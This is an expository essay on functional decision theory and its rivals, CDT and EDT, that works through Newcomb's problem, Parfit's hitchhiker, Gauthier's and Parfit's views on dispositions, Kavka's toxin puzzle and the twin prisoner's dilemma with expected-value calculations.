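# Functional decision theory and Parfit's hitchhiker: when to act as if your decision determines whether you exist

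## Three decision theories and a predictor

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. For about half a century, philosophers have argued mainly over two theories. According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose based on the effects of her acts, while according to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose based on what her acts would be evidence for. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer rival to both. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed that an agent should choose as if she were determining the output of her decision procedure and everything that depends on that output. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California.

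For most choices, the three theories lead to the same act. They disagree when someone acts on a forecast of what the agent will choose. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver saves a stranded traveller only if he foresees that she will pay him afterwards, when she no longer needs him. In more extreme cases, the forecast determines whether the agent exists. The oldest such case, Newcomb's problem, involves two boxes of money.

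### Newcomb's problem

All three theories share a way of adding up. An agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, according to how much she wants it. She then weights each utility by how likely the outcome would be if she acted in a certain way, and the total is the expected utility of that act:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and the hooked arrow means roughly "if I did a, o would come about". A ticket that pays $50 one time in ten is worth $5 by this formula, so an agent buys it at $4 and declines it at $6. Dollars stand in for utility here, as in most of the literature. The formula leaves open how to read the arrow, and the whole dispute is about that. Yudkowsky and Soares take this framing from James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, who held that the rival theories agree on how to value a prospect but disagree about the standpoint from which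 an agent should judge what her acts would bring about.

In Newcomb's problem, the disagreement can cost an agent a lot of money. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print, in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor, someone who acts on a forecast of what the agent will choose, studied her and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if he expected her to take only that box. He has been right 99% of the time with other people. He has now left, and nobody will change what is in the boxes.

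| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent asks how people fare who choose as she is about to choose. Given that she takes one box, the chance that it is full is 99%, and her expectation is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Given that she takes both, the chance of a full box is 1%, and her expectation is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. One-boxing looks better by $979,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure in one place, which is a slip; a little later they have the correct $990,000.)

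Now suppose she treats the contents of the boxes as fixed, since nothing she does now will change whether the million is there. Let p be the probability that it is. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is, and each column of the table shows the same difference.

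Neither sum contains a mistake. The probability that the box is full varies with the act in the first sum but is fixed in the second.

The puzzle does not require a predictor anywhere near 99% accurate, so the lack of one is not a reason to dismiss it. With accuracy R, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when R × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, that is, when R exceeds 50.05%. Neal (2026) emphasizes this point in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. He argues that someone with ordinary present-day means could run a real Newcomb experiment by exploiting statistical patterns in how different sorts of people choose, and that taking both boxes in it would plainly be rational. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 collection of that name, mentions monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas as settings where realistic versions might arise.

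Neal also sets out the conditions needed for the two sums to conflict, including some that are easy to miss. The agent must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since thinking before then might causally influence the prediction. She must care only about the money from this round, not about building a reputation for later rounds. And the predictor must be accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers separately. If 99% of people take both boxes, a predictor who always forecasts "both" is right 99% of the time, but the opaque box is always empty and one-boxing earns nothing. The expected payoff of $990,000 from one-boxing depends on the predictor's accuracy about one-boxers.

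Neal thinks a predictor could reach near-perfect accuracy only by simulating the agent's thoughts in detail. If the simulation is conscious, the agent can't tell while deciding whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causally affects whether the predictor fills the box. He argues that in this situation even an agent who follows CDT should take only one box.

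Philosophers have not settled the matter. The latest large survey of their views is the 2020 PhilPapers survey, described in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023). According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.03% of the 1,071 people who answered the question accept or lean towards two boxes, 31.19% accept or lean towards one, and 30.81% gave some other reply. (Respondents could endorse more than one answer, so the figures add up to slightly more than 100%.) Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Among 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one, according to a breakdown published online as *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. We can't tell from these numbers how many philosophers accept FDT, since a person may take one box on evidential grounds, functional grounds, or a hunch.

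### Three ways to fill in the arrow

EDT's rule is to choose the act that would be the best news, given everything you have observed. In symbols, where x is what the agent has observed and V the value of what she ends up with, she picks the act a that maximises

EDT: E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

E stands for expectation, and the upright bar for "given". The agent takes all the situations she thinks possible, throws out those that conflict with her observations, keeps those in which she does a, and averages the value over what remains. In Newcomb's problem this is the first of the two sums, so an EDT agent takes one box. (Strictly, she must give each act some chance beforehand. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, there are no one-boxing situations left to average over.)

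CDT's rule is to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause:

CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

The new element is "do", an operator that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for reasoning about interventions. It requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In Newcomb's problem, one chain of arrows runs from the agent's predisposition to the prediction and then to the contents of the box, and another arrow runs from her predisposition to her act. The act and the contents of the box together determine the payoff. To evaluate do(ACT = one box), the agent sets the act to "one box", cuts the arrow from her predisposition to the act, recalculates everything downstream of the act, and leaves the rest unchanged. The payoff is downstream of the act but the contents of the box are not, so the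 chance of a full box is p under either act, and a CDT agent takes both boxes.

*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) gives an older formula to the same effect, in which an agent maximises Σ P(K) × u(A, K). Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete specification of how the things she cares about might depend on what she does. Here two hypotheses are enough, "the box is full whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do". David Lewis, who also helped develop CDT, insisted that the agent weight these by her unconditional credence in K, not her credence in K given the act, so p is the same in both rows.

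FDT's rule is to choose the output of your decision procedure that would be best, counting everything that depends on that output. A decision procedure here is a rule, viewed as a mathematical function, that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. The formula is

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

where P is the agent's probabilities and G her graph. As with CDT there is surgery on a graph, but the knife goes in one step further up. The agent does not set the variable for her bodily act. She sets a variable for what her decision procedure returns when she has observed x, and G must show everything that varies with that output, whether the link is causal or not. In Newcomb's problem one arrow runs from the output to her act and another to the predictor's forecast, because the predictor has worked out what the same procedure returns. When she sets the output to "one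 box", the chance of a full box goes to 99%. When she sets it to "two boxes", it goes to 1%. She gets $990,000 against $11,000, the evidential figures by a method much closer to the causal one. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, have a slogan for it: "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

The agent's model contains a variable for the computation she is carrying out. This self-reference is harmless because she can name the result without knowing it, and a theorem of Stephen Kleene's from 1938 shows how to build descriptions that contain themselves in this way. The third formula also uses the observation x differently. In the first two formulas, x comes after the conditioning bar and rules out situations. In the third, x is an input to the function and only selects which output to set. An FDT agent therefore doesn't discard the situations in which she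 would have observed something else, which leads to most of FDT's stranger verdicts.

One objection is that an FDT agent who knows herself will be nearly certain that she is a one-boxer and that the box is full, so she might as well take the extra $1,000 at the last moment. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this misdescribes the alternative. To imagine taking both boxes, she has to imagine her procedure returning "two boxes" in these circumstances, and a predictor who is good at working out that procedure would then have forecast "two boxes" and left the box empty. This doesn't require a signal to travel back in time, because she is only declining to imagine her act changing while an accurate forecast of it stays the same. A CDT agent does imagine that, and thinks she should, because her act is the only thing still up to her.

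FDT's forerunners, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, include David Gauthier's article "Assure and Threaten" (1994) and Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), from which they also take a version of Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed what became known as updateless decision theory, in which the agent regards herself as a program and asks what would follow, wherever that program runs, if it returned one output rather than another. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory appeared as a long paper in 2010. His summary of it, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, begins by telling the agent to choose as though controlling the logical output of an abstract computation. Soares and Levinstein call FDT a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. Its reception among philosophers has been mixed. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang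 Schwarz (2018) reported that he had refereed the 2017 paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it after a second round of review, and that he thought the account was both wrong and badly presented. That paper's companion, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

### Calculators, scribes and lesions

Everything FDT adds to CDT rests on the claim that a forecast can depend on a later choice without the choice causing it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two working pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. When each adds 6288 and 1048, it displays 7336. Someone who has seen one display can be confident about the other, though neither affects the other. The displays match because both calculators compute the same function. The match doesn't require a common cause, such as the shared history of calculators on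 Earth, because a working calculator built by aliens on the far side of the universe would also display 7336.

When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of each "subjunctively depends" on that function. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the display had been different. If her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, there is no dependence of any kind between their colours, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

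On this account, a good predictor is like a second calculator. He may use a mental model of the agent, notes on paper or a computer simulation, but to the extent that his model is accurate, it produces the same output as she does. Errors weaken this link without destroying it, just as you can still learn a good deal about other calculators from one that occasionally misfires.

The calculators also show FDT's main technical weakness. The function must, mathematically, return 7336 on that input, so the question of what would follow if it returned something else is counterpossible, meaning that its "if" part is impossible. An FDT agent asks such a question every time she weighs an option she will not take. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no satisfactory theory of these conditionals, and that there is no established method for drawing the graph G from observation, as there is for causal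 graphs. They answer that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be false. Critics dispute whether subjunctive dependence is a definite relation at all, an objection best discussed with the case of the twins.

The distinction matters in the smoking lesion, a problem that Brian Skyrms introduced in 1980. An agent must decide whether to smoke in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion causes a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

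The smoking lesion problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. If smoking is as strongly correlated with the lesion as two-boxing was with the predisposition, the evidential expected values are $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so an EDT agent refrains. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking doesn't cause the lesion. Nearly everyone agrees with her here. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who helped found CDT, concluded in 1978 that a rational agent must treat the two problems alike, either taking both boxes and smoking or taking one box and refraining. They argued that since refraining seems silly, taking one box must be silly too.

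An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because her graph has an arrow from the output of her decision procedure to the prediction. She smokes in the smoking lesion problem because her graph there has no arrow from that output to the cancer, since a lesion doesn't compute what anyone will decide. The lesion affects her tastes, so she might be running either of two procedures, one for each set of tastes, and she can't tell which. Setting the output of the smoke-loving procedure doesn't change the probability of the lesion, q. Smoking therefore has the higher expected value, by q × $1,000, which is the value of a smoke times the probability that she is running that procedure.

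This also means an FDT agent doesn't take one box against every reliable predictor. If the predictor relies on her date of birth and happens to be right, his forecast is like the pink calculator in Tokyo, and she should take both boxes. Neal's realistic predictors, who rely on statistical patterns, may be more like the lesion than the second calculator, depending on whether the patterns reflect how people reason. So Neal's case for two-boxing in those experiments is a clearer objection to EDT than to FDT.

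The smoking lesion has a well-known weakness as an argument against EDT. Ellery Eells pointed out that an agent who feels a craving for a cigarette already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to that evidence. This "tickle defence" allows an EDT agent to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem badly confused, because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and the correlation would vanish. They advise philosophers to abandon it, but *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses it as the running example in developing another theory, on which an agent maximises her utility according to her own subjective model of what it would be under each act.

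Their cosmic ray problem shows the same fault more clearly. An agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she is almost certain that she will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be evidence that a ray had hit her, so EDT values that choice at $100 − $1,000 = −$900. An EDT agent therefore takes the $1, confirming her initial belief. CDT and FDT agents take the $100, because neither choice causes the ray to hit. EDT's formula does not rule out the initial belief, even if no sensible person would hold it.

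### Binding yourself, and choosing in advance

Yudkowsky also distinguished Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion by using precommitment, a step taken in advance that binds the agent to a later act. Suppose a CDT agent is offered a contract that forces her to take one box, before the predictor has examined her. Without the contract, she will take both boxes, and the predictor will very probably foresee this, so she expects $11,000. She expects $990,000 if she signs, so she should pay up to $979,000 for the contract. She would turn down a contract never to smoke, because it would not affect her arteries. The two problems therefore differ even by CDT's own standards. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, the one-box contract has negative value to her. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that it is odd for an agent to gain by having fewer options,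 and that real commitments have costs. An FDT agent facing an accurate predictor needs no contract, because she already chooses as she would have wished to bind herself. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess, accept that a rational agent may want to bind herself beforehand and still be right to take both boxes afterwards.

A policy is a plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Someone who will see either rain or sun, and can carry an umbrella or leave it at home, has four policies to choose from, one of which is to carry it only in the sun. In Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, the agent observes nothing before choosing, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that an agent should choose among policies, because she can always pick the policy of responding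 to each observation as an agent who chooses single acts would, but that agent cannot always imitate her. The FDT formula above ranges over single acts. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that ranges over policies, but think the difference matters only when several agents are involved.

A theory is updateless if it has the agent pick the policy that looked best before her observations and follow it whatever she then observes. This is a stronger demand than choosing among policies. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out, an agent who first takes her observations into account and only then selects a policy gains nothing by it; the same paper analyses FDT as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality. For everyday choices, updateless and ordinary agents behave alike, and a little algebra shows why. The expected utility of a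 policy π, judged in advance, is

EU(π) = Σ P(x) × E(V | x, π(x))

with one term for each possible observation x. If the probability of rain is the same whatever the agent plans to do about it, she can maximise each term separately, and the best plan for rain is just the best act once it rains. The two come apart when P(x) itself varies with π, so that her chance of ever making an observation depends on what she would do on making it. Parfit's traveller is in that position, because she will see the city only if the driver expects her to pay once she is there.

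## Parfit's hitchhiker: paying a driver who has already saved you

Derek Parfit invented the hitchhiker in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) to test the Self-interest Theory, according to which it is irrational for anyone to do what he believes will be worse for himself. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver there and offers a large reward for a lift home. He can't pay on the spot, so he promises to pay when they arrive. He is "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies. He also knows that he is "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him.

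Once he is home, paying would only cost him money. He knows he would therefore break his promise. He can't hide this, so the driver knows it too and leaves without him. In the 1984 printing he spends the night in the desert. Later writers usually have the traveller dying of thirst, which gives him more to lose but doesn't change the reasoning.

The hitchhiker would get home if he decided to keep his promise, but Parfit argues that he can't decide to do what he knows he won't do. To make that decision, he would have to believe that he was no longer someone who is never self-denying.

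Parfit concludes that the Self-interest Theory can be "indirectly self-defeating", meaning that a person who never acts against his own interests may do worse than he would with a different disposition. He doesn't conclude that the theory is false, because it gives each person one ultimate aim, that his life go as well as possible, and never being self-denying is not part of that aim. Under the theory, Parfit should make himself trustworthy before driving into the desert if he can, but handing over the reward would still be irrational.

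Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, defends the idea that a theory can recommend becoming someone who acts irrationally. In his example, based on the work of Thomas Schelling, a robber orders a man to open his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane so that threats no longer move him. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit argues that taking the drug was rational and burning the manuscripts was not. He thinks the same can be true of keeping a costly promise, where the promise-keeper's disposition is good for him and the payments it leads him to make are unwelcome side effects.

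### What payers and refusers lose

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a traveller is dying in the desert, and death would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't enforce this, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Her outcome depends on whether he takes her and whether she would pay once in the city.

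| | Driver takes her | Driver leaves her |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| She would refuse | $0 | −$1,000,000 |

Suppose a CDT agent has reached the city. Nothing she does at the cash machine can affect whether the driver picked her up, so she treats it as fixed. Paying would cost her $1,000 and bring about nothing she wants, so she refuses.

You might expect an EDT agent to pay, since she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. But she conditions on everything she has observed, and she has observed that she is in the city:

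E(V | OBS = in the city, ACT = pay) = −$1,000

E(V | OBS = in the city, ACT = refuse) = $0

The evidential decision theorist also refuses to pay. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box gave her good news about the contents of a box she couldn't see into. Here she already knows that she has survived, so paying would give her no further good news.

In the desert, both agents know themselves well enough to foresee this. Neither can honestly say that she will pay, and the driver will very probably notice. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an encyclopaedia-style article on the problem, the driver also asks the hitchhiker whether she has really thought through what she will do, and watches her face as she answers. She will therefore find it hard to convince the driver if she suspects that she will change her mind in the city.

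We can now compare a traveller who would pay with one who would refuse, before the driver has made up his mind. Their expected losses are:

Payer: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Refuser: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

The payer is better off by $979,010. Most of her expected loss comes from the 1% chance that the driver mistakes her honest promise for a lie.

The driver doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. If he predicts both payers and refusers correctly with probability R, a payer expects to lose R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000 and a refuser expects to lose R × $1,000,000. Paying is the better policy when R exceeds 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%. This is slightly below the 50.05% threshold in Newcomb's problem because the traveller pays only if she gets the ride, whereas the one-boxer gives up $1,000 even when the other box is empty.

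The threshold is this low only because a life is worth a thousand times the fee. In a version closer to Parfit's original story, where the traveller faces a cold night that she would pay $2,000 to avoid, the driver would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

Paying can also still be better if the driver is not equally accurate about both kinds of traveller. Let h be the chance that he takes a payer and f the chance that he takes a refuser. With the original stakes, paying is better whenever f is less than 0.999 × h, so a traveller who lies about paying does better than an honest one only if her chance of being taken is more than 99.9% of a payer's. If a gullible driver takes 99% of payers and 98% of refusers, the traveller would expect to lose $10,990 as a payer and $20,000 as a refuser, so she still has enough reason to be a payer.

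CDT and EDT agents can accept all of these figures. In the desert, either would gladly become someone who pays if she could. But each denies that the figures are still relevant to her decision once the driver has taken her to the city.

### Why an FDT agent pays

An FDT agent at the cash machine asks what her decision procedure should return, given the observation that she is in the city and owes the driver $1,000. Whether she pays depends on the answer. So does her earlier belief in the desert about whether she would pay, because she formed it by working out what she would do at the cash machine. That belief led to her rescue through ordinary causation, since it showed in her face and convinced the driver to let her in.

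She pays because setting the output to "pay" gives her a 99% chance of rescue and an expected loss of $10,990, while setting it to "refuse" gives her a 1% chance of rescue and an expected loss of $990,000.

The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes the link using the traveller's model of her own future decision procedure, which she runs while talking to the driver. The second calculator, which was in the predictor's head in Newcomb's problem, can here be in the traveller's own head, and the driver only has to read its output.

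Under FDT, the hitchhiker knows she is in the city but still considers the situations in which she never reached it. This is why she assigns a 1% chance to a rescue that has plainly happened, strange as that seems. According to *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an agent following Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory also pays, even without an updateless rule. She reasons that if her procedure had returned "refuse" in the city, she would have died in the desert. An updateless agent finds that the best policy includes paying when she sees she is in the city, and seeing the city gives her no reason to recalculate.

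The argument for paying depends on the traveller knowing whether she will pay. The driver detects lies, and a false promise isn't a lie if she believes it. Suppose she is confident she will pay only because her mother always told her she was honest. The driver sees that she is sincere and takes her to the city. If she would have been just as confident whatever her decision procedure returned in the city, the rescue doesn't depend on that output, and even an FDT agent has no reason of this kind to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares assume instead that their agents are smart enough to know what they would do on arrival.

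### Contracts, reputation and honour

A CDT agent could be rescued if she could sign an enforceable contract with a penalty for refusing to pay that was larger than the fee. Paying would then have the best effects, and a driver who knew about the contract wouldn't need to read her face. She would lose $1,000 for certain, compared with an expected $990,000 without it, so she should be willing to pay up to $989,000 for the contract on top of the fee. The contract changes her situation without changing her theory of rationality. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver rules this out by saying he doesn't want the bother of taking her to small claims court.

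The traveller would also pay to protect her reputation if word of a refusal would get around and cost her more than $1,000 in future dealings. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, removes this motive from a similar case adapted from David Hume. Two farmers would each do better by harvesting together than alone, and one farmer's crops ripen a week before the other's. The first farmer will get help only if his neighbour expects him to return it. But he is indifferent to his neighbour, and after the harvest he is selling his farm and retiring to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet anyone from the district again. Once his own crops are in, helping his neighbour would only leave him worse off, just as paying the driver would for the traveller.

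The case assumes that the traveller cares only about her life and her money. Many real people also hate to break their word. If betraying the driver felt as bad to her as losing $5,000, paying would be the better act given her preferences, whether she followed CDT, EDT or FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that many people think the traveller should pay, although the most common view is that a rational agent takes both boxes in an equivalent case where the boxes are transparent. They suggest this may be partly because cheating someone who saved your life seems immoral. If that is why people favour paying, their intuition supports honesty but gives little support to FDT.

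### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

David Gauthier wanted to change the theory of rationality. His book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defends "constrained maximisation". According to MacIntosh's outline of the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because having it gives you the highest utility you can practically attain in dealing with them. Once you have it, it is rational to act on it. On this view, the traveller should become trustworthy, and she acts rationally when she pays.

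Parfit accepts the first step and rejects the second. In his 2001 essay, he tries out several principles that might connect the two:

- It is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it because you reasonably believed that it would make your life go better.
- It is rational to act on it if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better.
- It is rational to act on it if you have reason to believe that having it now is making your life go better.

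The traveller should pay under either of the first two principles, since trustworthiness got her out of the desert and $1,000 is a small price. Parfit argues, using cases about threats, that Gauthier has to retreat to the third. But once she is in the city, she no longer needs to be trustworthy to be rescued. She would be better off if she could lose that trait just long enough to slip away from the driver, so under the third principle she should not pay. Parfit thinks Gauthier has shown at most that trustworthiness is in our interests while we are negotiating an agreement, and we may have to keep the agreement later.

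Parfit argues that being too trustworthy to walk away doesn't make it rational for the traveller to pay. In his view, she could have walked away in the relevant sense if nothing but her own dispositions stopped her, and the strength of a disposition doesn't make the act rational.

He also reports an objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan to the original version of Gauthier's argument. Gauthier began from the Self-interest Theory and claimed that, on this theory, we should believe his view instead because believing it would be better for us. Kagan objects that the two views are incompatible, so Gauthier's must be false if the Self-interest Theory is true. If the Self-interest Theory is false, it doesn't matter what we should believe according to it. Gauthier later dropped this starting point. Parfit replies that the benefits of believing something are still no evidence that it is true,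 and notes that Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality.

I find the objection about timing more telling for the traveller's case than the objection about belief.

 Even if she has excellent grounds for thinking that a trustworthy person acts rationally, she no longer needs the driver.

### Honouring an assurance

Parfit finished that essay in 1994 and notes that he hadn't taken Gauthier's latest work into account. In *Assure and Threaten*, published the same year, Gauthier turns from dispositions to ways of deliberating. He asks how the farmer must reason to give his neighbour a sincere assurance, and considers several ways of avoiding the conclusion that the farmer should return the help.

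Gauthier argues that being rational doesn't limit a person the way being a poor liar does. An act is possible for a rational person if she would do it given sufficient reason, so her rationality can't be what puts it out of reach. He therefore rejects the possible objection that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do.

Or perhaps the farmer's reasons change in strength. When he gives his assurance, he cares most about the benefits of the whole arrangement, but when the time comes to help, he cares more about the burden of helping. Gauthier answers that the farmer can foresee this change, and that he can't sincerely give the assurance if he knows the burden will later lead him not to help.

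Gauthier concludes that a way of deliberating is rational if using it best serves the agent's aim, counting both the acts it makes possible and those it recommends. A farmer whose way of deliberating lets him give sincere assurances gets his harvest in. An act is then rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, even when some other act would have better effects at the time.

Gauthier argues that an agent should honour an assurance if she still expects this to leave her better off than if she had never given it. Otherwise she should do whatever is now best for her. In his example, someone who foolishly promises to attend a minor meeting, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, should break the promise. But some assurances should be honoured even though they were irrational to give. A buyer who offers $100 for something he could have had for $50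 has made a poor offer, and if he felt free to ignore poor offers, nobody would sell to him.

The traveller passes this test easily. She would have died if she had given no assurance, and honouring it costs her $1,000. She should pay even if the driver would have settled for $500.

Gauthier and FDT agree here, but they can disagree in similar cases. Suppose the traveller learns in the city that a search party was about to find her when the driver stopped, and would have saved her for free. She would have done better to promise nothing, so by Gauthier's test she may keep the money. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before she knew about the search party, so she pays if the driver would have left behind anyone whose promise had an exception for such news.

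Suppose she had fainted before the driver arrived, and he took her because he knew how she reasons and correctly forecast that she would pay. She gave no assurance, so on Gauthier's account nothing restricts her choice, and she should keep her $1,000. An FDT agent pays, because the rescue depended on her output whether or not she promised anything.

Edward McClennen's "resolute choice", from *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), also changes the theory of rationality. A resolute agent chooses the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even where she would have chosen differently without a plan. She adopts the plan "take the ride, then pay" and pays. A "sophisticated" agent instead predicts what she will want to do later and considers only plans she would carry out, which excludes this one. Like Gauthier's test, resolute choice depends on something the agent did earlier,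 in this case adopting a plan, so it does not cover the traveller who fainted and had no plan to carry out.

### Kavka's toxin puzzle

Parfit and Gauthier both assume that the traveller can't sincerely promise to pay if she expects to have no good reason to pay. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) isolates this assumption. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it, and if you form the intention, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink.

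A day's illness is worth it for $1,000,000, so you have every reason to intend to drink. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you can foresee that you will have no reason to drink, it is hard to see how you could intend to tonight.

Kavka thinks that drinking could not be rational, so a rational person who knows herself can't form the intention to drink and doesn't get the money. Gauthier agrees that she can't intend to do what she expects to be irrational, but he concludes that drinking must be rational, and thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He imagines a device that straps you to a couch overnight and releases the toxin into your mouth in the morning. If the donor accepted this as proof of your intention, and you had no better way to convince him, you would surely use it, since $1,000,000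 is worth a bad night and a day's illness. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational to make up your mind to drink and spare yourself the night on the couch. An opponent can agree that making up your mind would be easier and still say that drinking tomorrow is pointless. Gauthier replies that, on this view, a rational person has to find a way around her own rationality.

Parfit thinks we might be able to acquire a disposition to do what we believe to be irrational, perhaps through drugs or hypnosis. You might then get the money and drink the toxin, yet still be irrational to drink it. The puzzle remains open. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the best course of action, then judged the recommended action irrational.

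Whether an FDT agent should drink the toxin depends on what the billionaire is detecting. If the agent's intention at midnight rests on an accurate forecast of what her decision procedure will output tomorrow, the money depends on that output, and she drinks for the same reason that the traveller pays. But people sometimes sincerely intend to do something and then change their minds. If she could do that here, the money would depend on her state of mind at midnight, whatever she did afterwards, and she should not drink the toxin.

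This is also where the two stories differ. The billionaire gains nothing if she drinks, so he only needs to look for a sincere intention. The driver wants $1,000, so if sincere travellers often changed their minds on the way to the cash machine, he would have a reason to consider whether they actually pay, not just whether they are sincere.

### Who reaches the cash machine

The traveller's decision in the city doesn't cause her rescue, and she won't find herself back in the desert if she walks away from the cash machine. According to FDT, her rescue still depended on what her decision procedure returns in the city, because she forecast that output while she was in the desert.

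If 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers break down in the desert, and the driver takes 990 of the payers and 10 of the refusers, then 99% of the people who reach the cash machine will pay. A causal decision theorist is right to point out that each of the ten refusers is $1,000 better off than she would be if she paid. A functional decision theorist points to the other 990 refusers, who never reached the cash machine but whose decision procedure would have given the same answer there.

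If the driver never made a mistake, only travellers who go on to pay would reach the city and face the choice. A traveller there might consider refusing, but none would refuse. If the driver made his forecasts by simulating travellers in detail, a traveller might also wonder whether she was the simulation.

The argument so far assumes that the same procedure produces the hitchhiker's forecast in the desert and her choice in the city. But by the time she reaches the cash machine, she has drunk some water and no longer fears dying, so she may reason somewhat differently than she did in the desert. The more her reasoning has changed, the less her earlier forecast depended on what she decides now.

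## Twins in a prisoner's dilemma: what makes two decisions one

The traveller's reason to pay is only as strong as the link between the driver's forecast in the desert and her choice in the city. The psychological twin prisoner's dilemma isolates this link by removing the driver, the promise and the journey. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. Each knows that the other reasons as she does, from the same considerations, and each wants only money for herself.

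| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent defects because nothing she does affects her twin, and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An FDT agent asks how her reasoning should end, given that her twin is going through the same reasoning. They get $1,000,000 each if it ends in cooperation and $1,000 each if it ends in defection, so she cooperates.

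These are the four payoffs from Newcomb's problem. A player gets $1,000,000 if her twin cooperates, which corresponds to the opaque box being full, plus $1,000 if she herself defects, which corresponds to taking the transparent box as well. Yudkowsky and Soares credit David Lewis with showing, in 1979, that the two problems have the same structure. Lewis favoured taking both boxes, so on his view rational twins defect. Someone who favours taking one box can use the same equivalence to argue that the twins should cooperate. The equivalence also makes Newcomb's problem harder to dismiss as a fantasy about predictors, because people who reason alike are common.

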